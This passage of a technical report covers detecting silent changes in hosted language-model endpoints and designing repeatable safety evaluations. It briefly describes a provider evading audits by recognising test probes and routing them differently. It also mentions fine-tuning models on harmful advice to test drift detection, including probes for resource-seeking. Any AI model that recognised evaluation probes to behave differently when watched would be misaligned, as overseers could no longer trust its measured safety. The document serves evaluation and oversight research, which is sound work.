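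Sequential tests are better suited to monitoring. One kind, the *e-process*, works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each response by a factor that averages at most 1 if the endpoint is unchanged. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that the stake on an unchanged endpoint has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

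For example, if a border input gives "Yes" half the time, the evaluator can multiply the stake by 1.5 after each "Yes" and by 0.5 after each "No", so that the multiplier averages 1. If an update makes the model always answer "Yes", the stake passes 20 times its initial value after eight responses. Splitting the initial stake between this bet and its opposite also covers a change towards "No", but detection then takes ten responses.

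The bet takes longer to detect a change that follows a long stable period. After 50 "Yes" and 50 "No" responses, the stake is less than a millionth of its starting value, and it would take 43 consecutive "Yes" responses to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The evaluator can restart the bet every week, but the 5% limit then applies to each week separately, which allows up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduces this to at most one in about 19 years, but detection then takes 18 responses instead of eight.

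Stability Monitor also accumulates evidence in this way, but Leshin and colleagues give neither the threshold nor a measured false-alarm rate. It compares every new set of responses with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline will make all the later comparisons suggest a change. Multiplying their results together as if each were new evidence can break the guarantee.

A *control chart* is an older solution. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds its normal value plus a small allowance, resetting to zero whenever the total would become negative. It signals a change when the total passes a threshold, so several small shifts in the same direction can trigger it. The evaluator has to set the threshold using data from a period without changes. In Li's study, a related chart stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected one real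 change in a grader only 8% of the time.

The 12-standard-deviation rule in the log-probability study is an informal control chart. It probably produces few false alarms, but the distribution of $S$ is unknown, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

### When the violation rate hasn't changed

All these methods test whether the distribution of outputs has changed, but a safety evaluator wants to know whether the violation rate has changed. Either one can change without the other.

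When Parasail moved its endpoint to new machines, the alarm was correct, but the move may not have affected which requests the model refused. One change in the log-probability study appears to have been even more superficial. The decoded tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a small change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back.

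The opposite case, in which safety behavior changes but the monitored output does not, is more dangerous. Suppose a provider loosens a filter that blocks requests about weapons. The prompt "x" never triggered the filter, so its log-probabilities stay the same while the violation rate could double. Sending the same harmless prompt more often would not reveal the change.

Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on a set of coding tasks. The distance explained about 39% of the variation in those differences. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both failed most tasks in different ways. They point out that the same test can instead be applied to whether each response passes a check. Using a safety grader as the check would test for a change in the violation rate, but would discard the extra information that makes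 the general test sensitive.

An alarm doesn't reveal the cause. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), outsiders can't directly tell whether a closed model or its deployment has changed. Only one of the seven hosting companies the paper examined disclosed the numerical precision of the models it served.

An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the safety test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that an audit result can become invalid when the model changes, although nothing in the result shows that it has. Monitoring can give a date after which the old result is in doubt, but the absence of an alarm doesn't confirm that the result still holds.

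### What a small set of safety prompts adds

An evaluator can cover part of this gap by regularly resending some safety prompts, including ones that the filters normally block. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of these requests whose type of outcome changed, for instance from a refusal to an answer. An answer that becomes more harmful doesn't change this share, so the evaluator also has to grade the content.

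Detecting a change also requires a baseline, because some outcomes change between identical runs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, up to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. If 4% of outcomes normally change, a set of 50 prompts will show two changes on average, and five or more about one time in twenty. An evaluator can get a baseline for an endpoint by running the set twice on the same day.

Repeating the same prompts has revealed changes that an overall score would not show. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August results for a model whose version was supposed to be fixed. In August, the model refused two veterinary questions that it had answered in June. One component of the measured bias had halved, while a related component had not changed.

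Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made a similar observation in a controlled experiment. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice and tested them with short sets of questions, each aimed at one tendency. One set, for example, tested whether the model sought more resources than its task needed, using 30 questions with six paraphrases of each. Kaplan reports that the method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. In a preliminary run, two of seven tendencies shifted clearly, but the overall score across all seven did not change.

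When one model reasoned before answering, its answers showed no shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A monitor that uses only the default setting could therefore miss a change that affects users who turn reasoning off. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often providers' updates have such effects.

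The number of prompts tested limits which changes an evaluator can detect. If a change affects 10% of all prompts, a random set of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one affected prompt. If the change affects 2%, the chance falls to 45%, and the evaluator needs about 150 prompts to raise it to 95%. The evaluator still has to distinguish an altered outcome from ordinary variation, for example by repeating the prompt.

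A small set of prompts also can't measure a low violation rate precisely. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes over a thousand prompts per date if each date uses different prompts. But a small set can show that the system now answers a particular request it used to refuse, which is a good reason to run the full test.

Evaluators can make the set more sensitive by choosing prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Suppose an endpoint complies with one such prompt in 10 of 20 responses before an update and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.014 from that prompt alone. Evaluators can infer little about the average violation rate from this increase of 40 percentage points, because they chose the prompt for its sensitivity. They also need to collect new baseline responses after choosing the prompts, because they selected them by their results.

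If the grader is a hosted model, it can change as well. To detect this, Li has the grader repeatedly score a fixed set of responses that people have already labelled. A change in the system being tested can't affect those scores, so a shift in them points to the grader. The method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs with a real change of grader version.

### Missing log-probabilities and recognisable probes

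The cheapest method requires log-probabilities, which are often unavailable. In the log-probability study, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock among the providers that did not offer them in March 2025. Access can also disappear during a study. On 24 September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens of output began failing on OpenRouter, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

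B3IT works without log-probabilities, but it needs a low temperature and a visible first token. Its developers could not see the first token on two of the endpoints they tried, because those endpoints hid the model's reasoning. Where neither method works, the evaluator has to compare sampled text, which takes more requests and detects less.

A provider could also recognise the probes. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to identify, and so is a published benchmark. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send such requests to the advertised model and all others to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that treating probes differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if discovered. They don't report any provider doing this.

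Private prompts that vary in wording and arrive at irregular times are harder to recognise as tests. Each new prompt needs its own baseline, so an evaluator can replace a few at a time and use the remaining prompts to compare new results with old ones.

If an evaluator keeps sending harmful requests as safety probes, the provider may restrict or suspend the account, and the evaluator could mistake the restriction for a change that affects all users. Sending the same probes from a second, independent account can help distinguish the two, if the provider's terms allow it.

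Cai and colleagues see more promise in *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can prove which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced tokens generated per second by about 3%. Only the provider can set one up, and a proof that covers the weights still would not cover a filter running on another machine.

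## Designing and recording an evaluation that can be repeated

Monitoring can reveal that an endpoint has changed, but if one condition was tested before the change and the other after it, monitoring can't make the comparison fair. So evaluators have to plan for changes before they send the first prompt. They also have to store enough data for others to check the result once the endpoint is gone.

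### Recomputing, rerunning and confirming

People call a result "reproducible" when it passes any of three checks. Anyone with the stored responses can *recompute* the result by grading and counting them again. Anyone with access to the endpoint can *rerun* the test with the same prompts and settings. Other researchers can try to *confirm* the finding with new prompts or on other models.

The usual definitions of reproducibility and replicability don't fit hosted models well. The Association for Computing Machinery calls a result reproducible if another team can obtain it with the original team's materials, and replicable if the other team can obtain it with its own. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* that repeating a study of a commercial model can fit neither definition, because the model may have changed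 while the original team's materials stayed the same.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence for AI agents that use tools, distinguishes recomputing from rerunning. Its "replay" feeds the stored model outputs through the defence again and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. Its "live replay" calls the models again, which the paper reports as a non-deterministic replication.

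| Check | What it can reveal | Possible after the endpoint is retired? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from stored responses | Errors in grading, counting or analysis | Yes, if someone kept the responses |
| Rerun on the same endpoint | Chance variation, or a change in the endpoint | No |
| Confirm with new prompts on the same endpoint | Whether the result depended on the original prompts | No |
| Confirm on other models | Whether the finding is more general | Yes |

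A retired name sometimes points to a successor. The old test script then still runs without an error, but it tests a different model.

Recomputing results from saved responses can't show that the responses were typical of the endpoint or that they came from it. Confirming a result on other models supports a general claim but can't settle a dispute about one endpoint. If a defence was reported to halve the violation rate on a retired model but has no effect on three current ones, the original result may still have been correct.

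### A baseline from March and a defence from June

Suppose an evaluator tests an endpoint without a defence in March and measures a violation rate of 4%. In May the provider tightens a filter, which lowers the rate without the defence to 2.2%. In June the evaluator adds the defence, repeats the test and measures 2%. The filter lowered the rate by 1.8 percentage points and the defence by only 0.2, but an evaluator who compared just the March and June results would conclude that the defence had halved the rate.

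A larger test makes the mistake look more certain. With 5,000 independent prompts in each month, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 1.3 to 2.7 points, which excludes the true effect of 0.2. If the evaluator runs both conditions in June with the same number of prompts, the interval runs from a reduction of 0.8 points to an increase of 0.4, which includes the true effect. Detecting a difference as small as 0.2 points with 80% power would take about 81,000 prompts per condition.

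Medical researchers face the same problem in *platform trials*, which keep one control group running while treatments join and leave. Patients who entered the control group before a treatment joined are *non-concurrent controls* for that treatment. Including them makes the comparison more precise because the control group is larger. But the kinds of patients who enrol and the routine care they receive change over time, so the earlier patients may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

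Statisticians can adjust for such changes if another treatment ran in both periods. Suppose a baseline and defence A run in March and June, while defence B runs only in June. The March data show how far A's rate lies below the baseline. If that gap is the same in June, adding it to A's June rate gives a second estimate of the June baseline. With equal sample sizes and variances in every group, combining the two estimates lowers the variance of B's estimated effect by an eighth compared with using the June baseline alone.

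The gain in precision depends on the assumption that the change in the endpoint moved the baseline and A by the same amount. The assumption would be wrong if the provider started to block encoded prompts that A already caught, because the baseline rate would then fall and A's would not. About 14% more concurrent trials would give the same gain without that assumption, so an evaluator who can still collect data should usually run those instead.

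In the original study, every trial in March lacked the defence and every trial in June had it, so no adjustment can separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the date.

### Running both conditions over the same period

A *concurrent control* is a comparison condition run over the same period as the condition under test. The simplest way to get one is to list every combination of prompt and condition, shuffle the list and send the requests in the shuffled order. If the provider changes a filter halfway through, the change affects both conditions about equally. Strictly alternating between conditions is almost as good, but the alternation can coincide with a regular pattern on the server, which random order avoids.

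Shuffling can still leave a few more defended trials on one side of a change by chance. *Blocking by date* prevents this. The evaluator divides the test into daily blocks, gives each block the same number of trials in both conditions and the same mix of prompts, and shuffles the order within each day. The evaluator then computes the difference between conditions for each day and averages the daily differences.

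The daily comparison is essential if the conditions have unequal shares on different days. In this example, the endpoint changes between two periods, and the evaluator ran most of the undefended trials before the change:

| | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 0.4 points |
| After the change | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 0.2 points |
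| All trials pooled | 182 of 5,000 (3.6%) | 116 of 5,000 (2.3%) | 1.3 points |

The pooled figure is more than three times the reduction in either period. Separate results for each period can also show that a change to the endpoint altered the defence's effect, for example because a new filter now stops some of the prompts the defence used to catch.

Conditions run at the same time can interfere with each other. If the undefended condition sends many harmful requests, the provider may restrict the account, which would lower the violation rate in the defended condition too. Using a separate account for each condition prevents this, but the provider may treat the two accounts differently. If the provider's terms allow a second account, the evaluator can swap the conditions between accounts halfway through. Each trial should start a new conversation, because a fallback triggered in one turn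 can carry over to later turns.

When two full conditions can't run together, for instance because the defence takes months to build, the next best design is a *repeated baseline*. The evaluator tests without the defence in March, then again in June immediately before and after the defended run. If the two June baselines agree, the evaluator should compare the defended run with them and use the March result only to measure how much the endpoint changed between March and June. A temporary change during the defended run could still go unnoticed, but sending a few hundred undefended prompts every day makes that less likely.

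Evaluators can also send some of the prompts to an open model on their own hardware. Its weights and software stay fixed, so a shift in its results points to a change in their grader or test program.

If the defence is the provider's own update, outsiders usually can't switch it off, but they may be able to test an older snapshot alongside the new one. When both snapshots use the same current filters, the comparison estimates the effect of the new weights but not of any filter the provider added to both.

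### Timeouts, blocked requests and malformed replies

Some trials end without a gradable response. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to count them, based on what the test is meant to measure. A request blocked by a safety filter is a valid result in a test of the whole endpoint, because the system prevented the violation, but it is missing data in a test of the model behind the filter. An error from a rate limit or a suspended account gives no information about either the endpoint or the model.

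Leaving out trials that time out can bias the violation rate downward, because compliant answers are usually longer than refusals and so more likely to exceed the time limit. Leaving out cut-off replies can cause the same bias, and these replies can also contain harmful text before the cut. If the grader returned a malformed verdict on a complete response, the evaluator can grade the response again.

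Counting every missing result as safe, and then every one as a violation, gives limits that need no assumption about why the results are missing. With $n$ requests, $x$ observed violations and $m$ missing results, the violation rate among those requests lies between

$$\frac{x}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{x+m}{n}.$$

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 requests in each of two conditions:

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
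|---|---|---|
| Violations | 38 | 20 |
| Missing results | 10 | 50 |
| Rate among usable responses | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Rate if all missing results are safe | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Rate if all missing results are violations | 4.8% | 7.0% |

The usable responses suggest that the defence works, but the limits range from a 2.8-point reduction in the violation rate to a 3.2-point increase. These limits account only for the missing results, so the evaluator still has to add sampling error. For the defended condition, this gives a range from 1.3%, the lower Wilson limit for 20 violations, to 8.8%, the upper limit for 70.

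Such wide limits can seem too pessimistic, since few people would expect every timeout to hide a violation. The evaluator can therefore also report what share of the missing results would have to be violations to reverse the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether that share is plausible. If none of the ten missing results without the defence was a violation, the defended condition would look worse once more than 18 of its 50 missing results (36%) were violations.

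In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule. They remove a result from the main tables if more than 5% of its trials fail for technical reasons, such as the endpoint timing out after a fixed number of retries or the testing environment breaking. The rule is easy to apply, doesn't depend on which defence looks better, and keeps broken runs from counting as successes for the defence.

However, the rule would keep both conditions in the example above, even though the missing results could reverse the conclusion. It would also discard results that are safe to use. If 600 of 1,000 undefended trials are violations with none missing, and 92 of 1,000 defended trials are violations with 80 missing, the defended rate is at most 17.2% even if every missing trial was a violation, compared with 60% undefended. The rule would still discard the defended condition because 8% of its results are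 missing.

The same thing happens with the paper's own figures. On one set of shopping tasks with the hosted model gpt-5.6-luna, the attack success rate was 0% with PACE and 2.2% with Progent, a rival defence. The rule allows up to 5% missing trials, enough to reverse that order. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the worst attack against the same model succeeded 8.1% of the time with PACE and 36.1% with CaMeL, another rival. Missing 5% of trials couldn't reverse that order. The main tables don't report how many trials are missing, so readers can't calculate the limits for either comparison. The appendix that should list the removed results doesn't, so it is unclear whether the rule removed any.

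Li, Wang and colleagues also treat a defended trial as invalid if the testing program never called the defence. This is fair when the testing program was at fault, but if the defence itself sometimes fails to start, excluding those trials makes the defence look more reliable than it is.

Retries also need a fixed rule that allows the same number in each condition. In a component study on a local model, Li, Wang and colleagues reran ten cases that had failed because of a software dependency, and then reported no technical failures. Rerunning them later did little harm because the model's weights were on local hardware. On a hosted endpoint, the repeated trials could have run on a changed system, so the evaluator should rerun some completed trials from both conditions at the same time.

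Some studies give every malformed reply a score of zero. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of how well models understand air traffic control instructions. Zero is the worst score for accuracy, but the paper also measures how often a model underestimates a risk, and zero would be the best score on that measure. A plan should therefore state whether a malformed reply counts for or against the system on each measure.

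### What the record should contain

Published papers often omit basic facts. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 software engineering papers from 2024 that experimented with language models. Eight did not name the model, only 29 gave the temperature, and 50 gave the prompts or templates. Dates are often missing too. In *The Moving Target*, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that model cards report trustworthiness scores without measurement dates.

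A full record of a hosted evaluation contains the following:

| Part of the record | What to store | What readers can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Model name requested, model name and any fingerprint returned, provider or reseller, type of account | Which system answered |
| Time | Date and time of every request, with the time zone | Whether a known change fell within the test |
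| Settings | Every setting, including those left at their defaults | Whether a default later changed |
| Filters | Whether filters and fallbacks were on, and the stop reason of every response | Which refusals came from a filter |
| Inputs | Full prompts after any transformation, system prompt, earlier turns | What the model received from the evaluator |
| Outputs | Raw responses before any processing, errors, all retries | Whether missing results affect the rate |
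| Grader | Exact version, instructions, settings, every verdict, human labels | Whether a change of grader explains a difference |
| Analysis | Dated plan, code, software versions, order of the trials | Whether the evaluator chose the method after seeing the results |

*RefusalBench*, the study of 19 models described earlier, shows several of these practices. Weidener and colleagues put the prompts in a public code repository and marked the version before testing any model. They also published the exact system prompt and explained how each access route delivered it. Each prompt has an identifier computed from its category, risk level, source record and seed. Editing the wording would not change the identifier, so readers need the marked version to check the text. Weidener and colleagues added one model later and graded it with two judges instead of the usual three. A single list of judges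 for the whole study would be wrong, so a record has to name the judges for each result.

*PACE* provides a machine-readable list of about 25 fields, including the version of every benchmark, the grader's instructions, the random seed and a code for each technical failure. The list has no field for the date of a request, which is a serious gap for the paper's two hosted models but unimportant for its local one.

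The parts of a record must also be linked, so that a reader can trace a published percentage back to the responses behind it. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes a one-way chain from preserved outputs, through versioned graders, to the summary tables. The same paper reports that editing the grader's instructions can change a study's conclusions, so those instructions need a version number, as the model does.

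The analysis plan should specify the main outcome, the number of prompts, the rule for identifying violations, the treatment of missing results and the date on which testing stops. A date in the evaluator's own repository is weak evidence that the plan was written before testing, because its owner can change dates and move version tags. Depositing the plan with an independent registry before testing establishes that the plan came first.

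Evaluators who can't publish harmful responses can still publish a *cryptographic hash* of the response files, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and show the files to approved reviewers. Reviewers can use the hash to confirm that these are the same files the evaluator had when publishing it, but not that the files came from the endpoint.

Even a perfect record of an evaluation lacks information that only the provider can supply. To apply a published safety evaluation to an endpoint, a reader needs to connect the evaluated version, the version that now answers requests and the content policy in force. *Silent Updates* calls this connection a chain of custody and found no complete one at any of nine model developers, though Anthropic provided part of one by naming the fixed snapshot it had evaluated. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the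 documentation of 13 developers and hosting companies and found that none met a slightly different standard, which includes a rule for when a change requires a new evaluation. Both papers judged public documents, so some providers may keep a complete chain internally.

### A drift-audit artefact for later readers

A record describes the endpoint as it was. A reader who repeats the study two years later and gets a different rate also needs to know whether the endpoint has changed since. *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 paper about a major machine learning conference, proposes that papers whose main claims rely on hosted models should come with a *drift-audit artefact*. It has three parts:

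- a small set of probes for properties that should stay the same, such as the format of an answer, the way the model calls a tool, or its refusal of a certain request;
- details of the original run in a form that a program can read;
- a script that sends the probes again at a limited cost.

Suppose a paper reports a violation rate of 2% and a later reader measures 9%. If the script shows that the endpoint now answers 12 of 20 requests it used to refuse, a change in the endpoint likely explains the difference. If the endpoint still refuses all 20, the reader should first look for differences in the prompts, settings or grader. The position paper predicts that such artefacts would make replications more stable and help researchers find the cause faster when results stop reproducing. Conferences could test both predictions by requiring the artefact in some tracks and not in others.

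Passing the probes wouldn't show that the violation rate is unchanged. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because some verdicts change between identical runs. Researchers therefore have to run each probe many times before publication and report how often it passed. Even if a model refuses in all 20 of 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its chance of answering is 14%.

The artefact also can't be used as a test once the endpoint is retired, although the failed requests do show that nobody can rerun the study. Because it compares two dates after the fact, it can't detect a change that happened during the original study and was later reversed, so concurrent controls are still necessary.

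### Whether results on closed endpoints can count as science

Some researchers avoid hosted models altogether. Schwinn and colleagues left them out of their study of graders, partly because providers change them without notice, and the audit by Fan and colleagues covers only open models. One could go further and argue that results on closed endpoints are not science, because other people must be able to check a scientific result, and checking a claim about a system requires that same system. The provider of a closed endpoint can change or withdraw it at any time, and outsiders can't verify that it is still the same, so on this argument nobody can properly check the claim.

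Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Of those 69, 18 seemed to provide complete materials, but on closer inspection only five had complete materials and code that others could run. The team reran those five studies up to 30 times each, for under $600 in total. They partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three. They warn that studies nobody can reproduce may become "time-bound artefacts" instead of contributing to lasting knowledge.

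The figure is weaker evidence against closed models than it seems. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use, which would have prevented a rerun on an open model too. Five of the 18 more promising papers relied on a retired model, the only obstacle Angermeir and colleagues name as specific to commercial models. Shared materials also made a large difference when Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate highly cited AI studies for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that shared code and data, and 33% of those that shared only data. The percentages match 6 of 7 studies and 5 of 15, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

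The five reruns also can't show how stable a fixed model is. Three of the original papers didn't specify the model version, so the team had to choose one. A fourth specified a version from June 2023, but the team used a later one. One paper had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, while the reruns gave an interval from 45.6% to 55.3%. Random variation between runs is far too small to explain that gap, but a different model version might explain it.

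One way to check a result on a closed endpoint, even if the run can't be repeated, is to grade the stored outputs again. If an evaluator reports that an endpoint produced 40 violations on 1,000 prompts in March, readers can grade the saved responses and count the violations themselves. Invented responses would pass the same check, so readers still have to trust the evaluator. Providers could remove much of this doubt by attaching a digital signature to each response, covering its text, the time and the model name.

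A replication needs to produce the same rate, within a reasonable margin, but not the same words. Researchers often misjudge that margin. Suppose a test finds 40 violations in 1,000 independent trials, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. The result of an identical test on an unchanged endpoint will fall outside that interval about 17% of the time, because the second result has random error too. A suitable range for the second result is 2.3% to 5.7%.

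Angermeir and colleagues counted an original value as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own reruns. This criterion is easier to meet when the reruns vary more. One study's precision in detecting vulnerable code varied between 50% and 82% in the reruns, so the original 75.2% passed. Another study's score for parsing computer logs varied only between 0.896 and 0.902, so the original 0.881 failed, although it was only 0.015 below that range. For a safety test, the evaluator should instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter, as in a non-inferiority test.

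An evaluation of a closed model can be repeated only until the provider retires the endpoint. Evaluators can run the same test in parallel on an open model, which later readers can repeat even after that. If readers get the same result on the open model, they know that the prompts, grader and analysis work as described. They still can't verify the closed model's result, and an open model usually lacks the provider's filters.

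The argument against closed endpoints therefore holds for some claims but not others. A rate measured in March can't show that the endpoint *is* safe in October unless someone has tested it again. Stored responses can provide good support for a dated statement about what the endpoint did in March. A general claim, such as that repeated attempts raise violation rates, doesn't depend on any single endpoint if other teams have confirmed it on several models, including open ones. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) describes an older test of this kind of independence. Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and 63.5% passed by his standard, which required at least 75% of a paper's claims to hold. Reimplementing a paper from its description avoids inheriting programming errors from the original code.

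### What providers and official rules offer

Providers could make hosted evaluations easier to repeat in several ways:

| Offer | What outsiders could do with it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshots | Rerun a test on the same weights | Filters, routing and hidden instructions can still change |
| Dated change logs | Separate trials from before and after a change | Faults that the provider hasn't noticed |
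| Longer retention | Rerun a study after its publication | The old weights may sit behind new filters |
| Evaluator access to retired models | Settle a dispute years later | The provider decides who gets access |

Change logs are probably the easiest of these to provide, and they would help every study under way. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, accepts that providers need to make small changes but asks them to disclose every one, so that users can check whether their applications still work. He also wants more providers to return log-probabilities, at least for open models and models behind the frontier, where he sees no risk of someone using the log-probabilities to copy the model. The ICML position paper recommends machine-readable change logs and version numbers that track behaviour. An evaluation script could use such a version number to stop automatically when the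 endpoint changes.

Providers already offer frozen snapshots, but they make different promises about them. In documentation quoted by Angermeir and colleagues, OpenAI states that for a pinned model "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Anthropic's narrower promise covers the weights and leaves room for changes to filters. Angermeir and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI's promise holds in practice.

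Providers also retire snapshots quickly by the standards of research. Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun the studies in 18 papers from 2024, and five relied on a model that had already been retired when the team began. Keeping snapshots available longer would require a provider to reserve hardware for models that few customers use, and would leave old weaknesses open to attackers. Limiting access to approved evaluators would reduce both problems. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later access possible but doesn't entitle outside evaluators to it. Repeating an old test of the whole endpoint would also require the provider to preserve the filters and hidden instructions that ran with the model.

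Official rules cover only part of this. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, commit to evaluations of their most capable models that are reproducible and have internal and external validity. A company could probably meet that commitment with good records and its own reruns, even if outsiders could never repeat the test. In the United States, the 2026 NIST report by Keller and colleagues covers the statistical analysis of results. Checking such an analysis requires the result for each question and each repeated answer, which a provider could publish even for a model it no longer serves.
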